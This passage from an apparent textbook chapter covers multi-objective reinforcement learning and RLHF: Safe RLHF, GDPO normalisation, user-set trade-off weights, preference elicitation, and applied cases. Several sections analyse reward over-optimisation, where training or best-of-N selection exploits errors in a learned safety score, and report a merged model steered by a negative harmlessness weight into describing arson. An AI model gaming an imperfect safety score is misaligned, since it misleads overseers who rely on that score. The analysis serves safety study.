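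Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they limited the average cost instead because this made training easier. Very safe answers can therefore offset dangerous ones, as clean days can offset dirty ones under the power plant's yearly limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that guarantees this with a chosen probability. Another follow-up, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates answers.

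### Normalising each reward separately

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalising the total.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA show that adding rewards together before normalising them discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before adding the results, giving −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the sums across the whole training batch.

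They also claim that GDPO can distinguish between answers with equal totals. It can't when there are two equally weighted rewards and every answer in the group has the same total, because by GDPO's formula the two sets of advantages cancel exactly. This happens in their example, where three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With three or more rewards, the advantages may not cancel.

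*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves the broader point that adding the rewards before normalising makes all answers with the same weighted sum indistinguishable, while normalising each reward separately generally does not. Telling these answers apart is of no use to someone whose utility is the weighted sum, as with policies A and B at a weight of 1/3 on performance.

Normalising each reward separately also changes the weights, because dividing a reward by its standard deviation has the same effect as dividing its weight by that number. The standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt. In a group of 16 answers, the standard deviation is about 0.52 for a reward that half of them earn and 0.25 for one that all but one earn. Relative to the first reward, the second therefore counts about twice as much as its stated weight suggests. When 15 of the 16 answers are short enough, the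 one that is too long gets an advantage of −3.75 on length, which may be why GDPO enforces length limits so well.

Equalising the rewards can also make training more stable. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that in a plain sum, the reward that varies most dominates. In its test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy with separate normalisation stayed at its peak (73.0% on a set of school maths problems), while accuracy with a plain sum peaked early and then drifted down. According to *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), when rewards conflict, so that one rises as the other falls, their sum barely varies, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies noise.

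Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on three kinds of tasks. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. The next table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, after training for both correctness and length.

| Training | Correct | Longer than 4,000 tokens |
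|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO was better than GRPO on both objectives, but with the ordinary length reward, both methods made the model less accurate than it was before training. On MATH, an easier set of problems, though, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO with the same model, at 94.1% against 93.9%.

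Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect of changing the weights to the fact that writing short answers is easier, and so much faster to learn, than solving problems.

Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct was more effective, as the last two rows of the table show. With this reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of overlong answers. The new reward is a nonlinear function of the original two, applied to each answer, so no weighting of the original rewards could have expressed the same preference.

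Later methods adjust the weighting further. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives less weight to rewards the model already earns reliably, and reduces to GDPO without this adjustment. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but claims only that its method is compatible with GDPO, not that adding it always helps. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues work directly with preference data. They argue that a weighted loss can miss updates that would improve every objective, and report better trade-offs with their own method on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models.

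### Whether users can set the trade-off at run time

Users can usually shift a model's behaviour in the intended direction by changing the weights. In *Beyond Compromise* (2026), the distribution of scores shifted clearly as the weights changed from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and answers became more detailed as helpfulness gained weight. Stating the weights in an ordinary model's prompt is less reliable. *MATO* (2026) found that such methods gave good answers but unevenly spread trade-offs, while models trained for different weights gave a smooth range.

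Matching the behaviour of a model trained for the requested weights is harder. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained MODPO models at a few weights. For the weights in between, they tested using the nearest trained model and averaging the parameters of the two neighbouring models. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched direct training. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

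Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, instead train one model that receives the weights in its prompt, much like the weight-conditioned networks for robots. Their method, MAESTRO, draws the training weights from an adversarial distribution. With up to three objectives, it had the best front on most tasks and took the fewest resources to train of the methods compared. Its lead was largest at trade-offs that get too little training when the distribution of weights is fixed.

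The choice of weights matters little for some pairs of objectives because they rarely conflict. In data with human ratings, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in 3% of comparisons, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity favoured different answers in 77% of comparisons, and changing the weights traded one off against the other. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that even helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less if developers rewrite the training prompts to involve several objectives at once. Rewriting the prompts raised the average reward by 4.6% when the model trained on all objectives together.

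Intermediate weights can also have unwanted effects. Shi and colleagues combined three models that specialised in coding, safety and general answer quality. Alone, the models solved 41.7%, 26.2% and 27.4% of a set of coding problems. At nearly equal weights, the combination solved 22.0%, fewer than any of the three. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, it solved 45.1%, more than any of them.

Their method accepts negative weights. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the combined model described how to set fire to a house. A service that lets users choose weights therefore has to restrict the range, and the restriction works only if users can't run the separate models themselves.

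### When the learned safety score is wrong

A user who sets a weight on harmlessness is weighting a network's estimate of it. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test answers as safe or unsafe. An accuracy of 85% may be good enough to compare two models, but training favours answers that score well, including those that score well by mistake.

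The exponential form shows how quickly such mistakes can grow. Suppose 1% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are unsafe but the cost model considers them safe. Suppose also that they seem more helpful and therefore score 2 points higher than the other answers. After training, their share is

0.01e^(2/β) / (0.99 + 0.01e^(2/β))

This is 7% with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.5 and over 99% with β = 0.2. A limit on the average cost would not prevent this, because the measured cost stays low, so the multiplier does not rise.

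The same problem arises without training when a system generates many answers, discards those that a safety filter rejects and returns the most helpful of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses how searching for a high reward in this way can amplify the filter's mistakes. If 1% of the accepted answers are unsafe and these always seem the most helpful, the system returns an unsafe answer about 10% of the time when choosing among 10 accepted answers and about 63% of the time when choosing among 100.

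Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this kind of over-optimisation in 2023, measuring quality with a stronger reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found that optimising an imperfect score can eventually reduce quality by this measure, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of many answers. The textbook recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts.

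Automatic scores can also exaggerate the conflict between objectives. On data rated by GPT-4, Tsoi and Dönmez found that no MODPO model improved both objectives, even though the objectives rarely conflicted in the data. Many of the models wrote long, repetitive answers, and some models averaged about 970 words per answer. When the researchers blocked repetition during generation, the same models' answers became about half as long and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Repetition therefore probably caused much of the apparent conflict.

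## How operators choose from the set

After an algorithm returns a set of policies, an operator has to pick the one the robot will follow. Operators whose utility is a weighted sum could enter their weights and take the policy with the highest score, but this works only if they know what the weights mean.

### Why weights don't measure importance

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) write in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that equal weights imply that the user cares equally about all objectives. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) describe weights in *Navigating Trade-offs* as the relative importance of each objective. Both descriptions hold only if the objectives have comparable scales.

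Suppose the delivery robot's operators add energy as a third objective. A run uses 2 units of energy with policy A, 6 with B and 4 with C. With equal weights, the operators choose the policy with the largest sum of the three objectives. The last column gives the sums after an engineer switches to energy units ten times larger, so energy use becomes 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Policy | Performance | Safety | Energy | Sum | Sum with larger energy units |
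|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | −2 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| B | 5 | 6 | −6 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| C | 7 | 2 | −4 | 5.0 | 8.6 |

Equal weights select A in the first case and B in the second, although the robot's behavior and the operators' preferences are the same in both. To express their original preference in the second case, the operators would have to raise the weight on energy from 1/3 to 10/12 and lower the other two to 1/12 each. The weight on energy would then be two and a half times as large, even though energy matters no more to them than before.

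Because weights are rates of exchange between objectives, it is better to ask operators how much extra energy they would use to gain a point of safety than to ask how important safety is.

A common remedy is to rescale every objective so that it runs from 0 for the worst policy in the set to 1 for the best. This removes the units, but the effect of the weights then depends on which policies are in the set. After rescaling, A scores 2.00 in total, C 1.50 and B 1.33, so equal weights select A. Adding a fast but wasteful policy with a performance of 7, a safety of 3 and an energy cost of 42 shrinks the differences in energy between A, B and C to almost nothing on the new scale. The totals become 2.23 for B, 2.00 for A and 1.95 for C, so equal weights now select B, even though the added policy itself scores only 1.17.

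Engineers mostly adjust weights until the resulting behaviour looks right. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found that nearly all expert practitioners used this strategy.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

Operators can compare finished policies instead of choosing weights, which is often easier than judging hypothetical trade-offs. With two objectives and a linear utility, they need very few comparisons. An operator who prefers B to A must have a weight on performance above 1/3, and one who prefers B to C must have a weight below 2/3. These two preferences select B, whether the exact weight is 0.4 or 0.6. In a larger set, each comparison between two neighbours rules out every policy on one side of a corner weight. An operator who starts in the middle and halves the set each time could find the best of 45 policies in six comparisons.

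This shortcut fails when the utility is nonlinear, when there are more objectives or when people make mistakes. Zintgraf and colleagues designed a more general method. It models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which gives every value vector an estimated utility and a measure of its uncertainty. After each answer, the method updates the estimates and picks the next policy to show, favouring those with a good chance of beating the best one so far, either because their estimate is high or because it is very uncertain.

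The method can ask its questions in several ways:

- **Pairwise:** the user compares the previous winner with one new policy.
- **Ranking:** the user inserts each new policy into an ordered list of all the earlier ones.
- **Clustering:** the user names a single best policy and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested these methods on simulated users with five objectives and randomly generated utility functions. For the same number of policies shown, pairwise questions gave the worst results, especially when the simulated users made many mistakes. Ranking was generally best, though its lead over clustering was not significant at the higher error rate. Assuming a linear utility with equal weights at the start also helped, but only for the first few questions. Keeping this assumption throughout gave a worse final choice than never making it.

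In the next study, 50 people chose between job offers that differed in salary, length of probation and days of work from home. They had one minute for each type of question. On average they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 of each other type, and all the types led to offers of similar quality. Each answer to a ranking question is therefore more informative but takes longer to give. Most participants still preferred ranking. But they were following a written description of someone else's preferences, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds people's own preferences.

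#### What a wrong answer costs

The program simulated users' mistakes by adding random noise to each utility before comparing two policies. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. With the larger value, a user gives the wrong answer 24% of the time when the true utilities differ by 0.1, but less than 2% of the time when they differ by 0.3. Most mistakes therefore happen between policies that are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one loses little utility.

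A mistake does more harm if the software uses it to judge other policies. An operator whose true weight on performance is 0.3 values A at 5.9, B at 5.7 and C at 3.5. If she wrongly picks B over A, she loses 0.2. If she accidentally clicks on C when comparing it with B, software that treats every answer as correct will infer a weight above 2/3 and rule out A without ever showing it. She then ends up with C and loses 2.4. A Gaussian process treats answers as uncertain, so one mistake doesn't rule anything out. Ranking also keeps the earlier policies on the screen, so the user can reorder them.

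#### Two traffic experts in Amsterdam

Zintgraf and colleagues then tried the method with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. The researchers had simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas, running each of 256 traffic-control settings ten times. The 11 objectives were delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. After the researchers removed dominated settings, 75 remained.

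Both experts used pairwise questions and ranking, stopped when they were satisfied, and preferred ranking. Neither looked at more than 22 settings in a session, and no session took much longer than six minutes. The experts chose the same setting with ranking but different settings with pairwise questions, so at least one expert's final choice differed between the two methods. Two people are too few to show that ranking is more reliable, but the result is a reason to repeat the selection with another method before deploying a policy.

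### Summaries of large sets

A set with hundreds of policies is hard to read as a table of numbers, so Osika and colleagues group policies by both their value vectors and their behaviour. They run each policy 50 times and pick out its five most important states, which are those with the largest gap between the estimated returns of the best and worst actions. Two policies count as close in behaviour if their five states are similar. The method offers several groupings that weight values and behaviour differently, and it illustrates each group with short videos of the important states.

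The main example from Osika and colleagues has 12 policies for a simulated car on a motorway. The objectives are speed, avoiding collisions and staying in the right-hand lane. All 12 avoided collisions, so their values differed mainly on the other two objectives. When the researchers grouped the policies once by values and once by behaviour, the two groupings mostly agreed no more than they would by chance. For instance, three of the fastest policies had similar values, but videos showed that two of them overtook flexibly while the third always stayed far behind the car in front.

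The groups scored clearly better than those from a standard clustering method in two of the four test environments, and about the same in the other two. These scores measure how compact and well separated the groups are, but not whether the groups help anyone make a better choice.

#### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

Two policies that tie at a corner weight can still differ greatly, so a tiny change in the weights can cause a large change in values, as in the earlier switch from A to B. Behaviour can also change greatly when the values hardly change. Suppose B follows a main road, and another policy, with values (5.2, 5.8), takes a short cut through a hospital courtyard. The two tie at equal weights. If an operator moves the weight on performance from 0.49 to 0.51, each objective changes by only 0.2, but the robot will drive past the patients' windows. Like many neighbouring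 policies, the two might differ in only one state, the junction where the routes divide.

Mone and colleagues built a tool that looks for such pairs. It records 50 runs of each policy, and a neural network turns each run into a short list of numbers, with similar runs getting similar numbers. The tool then checks whether policies with similar values also behave similarly. In a version of the submarine task with treasures on both sides of the starting point, neighbouring policies may head in opposite directions. Two measures of agreement between values and behaviour, where 1 is perfect, were only 0.51 and 0.47 in that version, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 in one where the treasures lie along a smooth curve.

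A high average can hide exceptions. On a set of 160 policies for a one-legged hopping robot, both measures were about 0.95, but the tool still found neighbouring policies that moved very differently. In one case, a policy lunged forward with large, abrupt movements while its neighbour stayed upright and moved smoothly. Mone and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether such a difference matters.

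### Sets built for practical problems

Researchers have computed such sets for several practical problems, but the choice of a policy has usually been the least developed part of the work.

#### Power grids

Grid operators can relieve overloaded lines by changing how substations connect them. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained policies to do this with three objectives: keeping spare capacity on the lines, staying close to the default layout and switching rarely. They used Deep OLS Learning, with a version of PPO as the solver, on a simulated grid with five substations. They don't state how many policies the sets contained.

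Linear support came closer than training at random weights to a reference set built from both methods' results, with an average distance of 0.84 rather than 2.22. Its hypervolume was also higher, at 45 against 37, but that difference is meaningless given standard deviations of 27 and 32.

A program, not a grid operator, chose from these sets. It picked the policy that kept the grid running longest, leaving out policies trained on only one objective. The table compares this policy with an ordinary agent trained only on spare capacity. The figures are the share of the simulated week that the grid kept running, and the outages are lines that a simulated attacker disconnected at random.

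| Line outages | Policy chosen from the set | Single-reward policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Up to two a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
| Up to four a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

The comparison favours the set, because the program could pick the best of several policies while the ordinary agent had only one. The figures are also noisy, probably because there were only two test scenarios. The policy from the set did better with some outages than with none, and the ordinary agent did better with four a day than with two. In the selection rule, how long the grid kept running mattered most, but it was not one of the three objectives, so the set served mainly to supply varied candidates for a separate test.

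#### Mobile networks

*From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which software takes over the choice of weights. The system, developed at the telecom company Ericsson, controls how much data a mobile network packs into each transmission. The two objectives are the amount of data delivered per packet and the radio resources used. A single neural network, trained with a distributed version of the envelope method, takes the weights as an input, so there is no list of policies to choose from.

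The operator writes a request in ordinary language, such as maximum throughput with 99.99% reliability for one group of users. A language model turns the request into a formal problem with objectives and limits. A second program tries weights, measures the results and adjusts the weights once per second. In a two-minute simulation, reliability for that group was above the target 94% of the time.

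The experiments also show that a weight is a poor guide to its effect. With all the weight on data delivered, the network sent such large packets that about 60% of transmissions failed. Throughput was highest when that weight was about 0.34, so an operator who set it to 1 to maximize throughput would have got a quite different result.

Delegating the choice has its own risks. After fine-tuning, the language model translated 98% of test requests entirely correctly, up from 11%, but the other 2% had errors in their objectives or limits. The system can also relax a requirement it cannot meet. In one test, it lowered a minimum data rate for users with poor reception, and total throughput rose by 4.8%. Relaxing a requirement may be sensible for video streaming, but it would be alarming if the requirement concerned safety.

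#### Epidemics

*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) studied how Belgium could have ended its first lockdown in May 2020. Each week, a policy decides how far to restrict contacts at work, at school and in leisure time. The two objectives are to keep hospital admissions (or infections, in a second version) low and to limit the number of social contacts people lose. The simulation used an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policymakers.

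Pareto Conditioned Networks uses a single network that takes a target instead of weights. The operator enters the outcome she wants and the time available, and the network chooses actions that led to similar outcomes in stored runs. She doesn't have to weight objectives measured in different units, and the method can find policies outside the CCS.

For comparison, Reymond and colleagues simulated 100 policies, each with a fixed level of restrictions. The learned policies were better than almost all of these, in some cases with over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. Under the strictest policies, each person lost more than a thousand contacts over four months. The study appeared two years after the lockdown and does not report policymakers choosing any of the policies. The researchers advise public health experts to interpret the results carefully and to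 consider the economy, well-being and education too.

#### Reservoirs

Dam operation is a standard example in this field. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms on a realistic problem, a model of the Nile basin, and found that methods designed specifically for water management outperformed leading general algorithms. Operators who want a good set of policies may therefore do better with an older, specialised method.

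The Amsterdam experts are the only real operators in these examples who picked an option themselves. They chose among simulated settings that no learning algorithm had produced, and the paper doesn't report whether the city used the result.

### Choices that affect several parties

People who care about a policy often disagree about how much weight to give safety. Suppose three residents' groups give the delivery robot's safety a weight of 0.9 and its performance 0.1, while the local shopkeepers give safety 0.2 and performance 0.8.

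| Policy | Each residents' group | Shopkeepers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.3 | 2.4 | 6.08 | 2.4 |
| B | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.73 | 5.2 |
| C | 2.5 | 6.0 | 3.38 | 2.5 |

A has the highest average, but B is best for whichever party is worst off. An average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, here with a weight of 0.275 on performance. A CCS therefore always contains a policy with the highest average. Other ways of combining the parties' utilities may require mixtures or policies outside the CCS.

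Kim et al., in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, consider a whole family of such rules, the generalised p-means:

M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n parties. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest utility. The algorithms compute a small portfolio that contains a nearly optimal policy for every p in this range. Of the three policies in the table, A and B would be enough. The parties would then only need to discuss how much priority to give whoever is worst off.

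These rules assume that different parties' utilities can be compared, which raises the problem of units again. Doubling all the shopkeepers' scores would not change their own ranking of the policies, but it would give B the highest average instead of A. There is no obvious way to decide which scale is right.

Voting doesn't need a common scale for the parties' utilities. With two objectives and linear utilities, the parties can be ordered by their weight on performance, and the middle party's favourite policy never loses a majority vote against another policy in the set. With three objectives, majority votes can form a cycle. For example, if three policies have values (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), and three parties each care only about a different objective, the second policy beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. The result then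 depends on the order of the votes.

#### Whether users may lower the weight on safety

All these rules count only the parties who take part, and a pedestrian who meets the robot usually has no vote. This matters when deciding whether a user should be free to lower the weight on safety. A patient who accepts more side effects for a more effective treatment takes the risk herself, so there is a strong case for letting her decide. The case is weaker for a shopkeeper who wants faster deliveries, because the risk falls mostly on other people.

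Fixing the trade-off completely also has drawbacks. A user may know something that the designers didn't, such as that today's parcel contains urgently needed medicine. If the only permitted setting is very cautious, people may stop using the robot and send a van instead, which could be more dangerous.

A reasonable compromise is to let users choose freely among policies that meet a limit set by someone who is responsible for the risk to others. This limit should apply to safety rather than to its weight. Suppose the rules require a weight of at least 0.4 on safety. Among A, B and C, this excludes C, which scores 5.0 at that weight while B scores 5.4. But if an upgrade raised C's performance from 7 to 9, C would score 6.2 and become the best permitted choice, even though its safety would still be only 2. A minimum safety of 3 would exclude C in both cases.

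### When an objective is missing

If the designers leave an important objective out of the reward vector, even an exact CCS can omit the policy people would want most.

Suppose the designers didn't include noise as an objective. Policy F, worth (2, 5), is silent, while the noise penalties of the others are 3 for A, 4 for D, 5 for B and 6 for C and E. With noise as a third objective and equal weights, F has the highest total, at 7, followed by A and B at 6. But B and D dominate F on performance and safety, so any algorithm that optimizes only these two objectives will discard it. The operators can't correct this later by giving noise a weight, because F is no longer in the set. They have to add noise as an objective and search again.

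The epidemic study has a less obvious omission, which is that its simulation ended on 31 August and did not count later hospital admissions. Some policies trained to limit admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections then rose quickly, but most of the resulting admissions would have come after the simulation ended, so these policies looked good on both objectives. Other policies with similar values did not have this problem. Reymond and colleagues found the problem only by examining how the policies behaved and how many infections they caused.

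Comparing how policies behave, as Mone and colleagues do, can help people notice such omissions. If two policies have nearly the same values but one drives through the hospital courtyard, an operator may realise that noise matters. But the comparison covers only the policies in the set, so it would not reveal a problem that all of them share or show her the silent policy F.

### When the environment changes

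A value vector describes a policy's results in the environment where they were measured. If the delivery robot learned on dry streets and has to work on ice, its score on the performance objective stays the same, but policies that rely on hard braking become much less safe.

| Policy | Performance | Safety when dry | Safety on ice | Equal weights, dry | Equal weights, ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
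| A | 1 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| D | 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| E | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| F | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Operators with equal weights would have deployed B, which was the best policy on dry streets but is worse than A, C and D on ice. If they entered the same weights again, the software would still select B because it would use the old values. New measurements would let them switch to A or C, but not to D, which is now the best policy. D is missing from their set because linear support never had to find it.

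Separate rewards make such a change easier to detect, because operators can compare measured safety with the value they expected. If safety varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4, the average over 25 runs has a standard error of 0.8, so a fall from 6 to 2 would be obvious within 25 runs. But a change in the risk of a rare collision could go unnoticed for thousands of runs.

Some methods respond to changes automatically. The mobile network adjusts its weights every second, and the adjustable multiplier described earlier reacts when measured safety falls below the limit. Both can choose only among behaviours the agent has already learned. On ice, a robot that has learned only A, B and C would have to use A to keep its expected safety above 3 in every run, which lowers its performance to 1. If it had also learned D, it could have a performance of 3 and a safety of 6.

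Keeping a larger set gives some protection against changes in the environment. D was on the Pareto front even on dry streets, so a Pareto coverage set would have included it. But a change can also favour a policy that used to be dominated, and then the operators have to train again.
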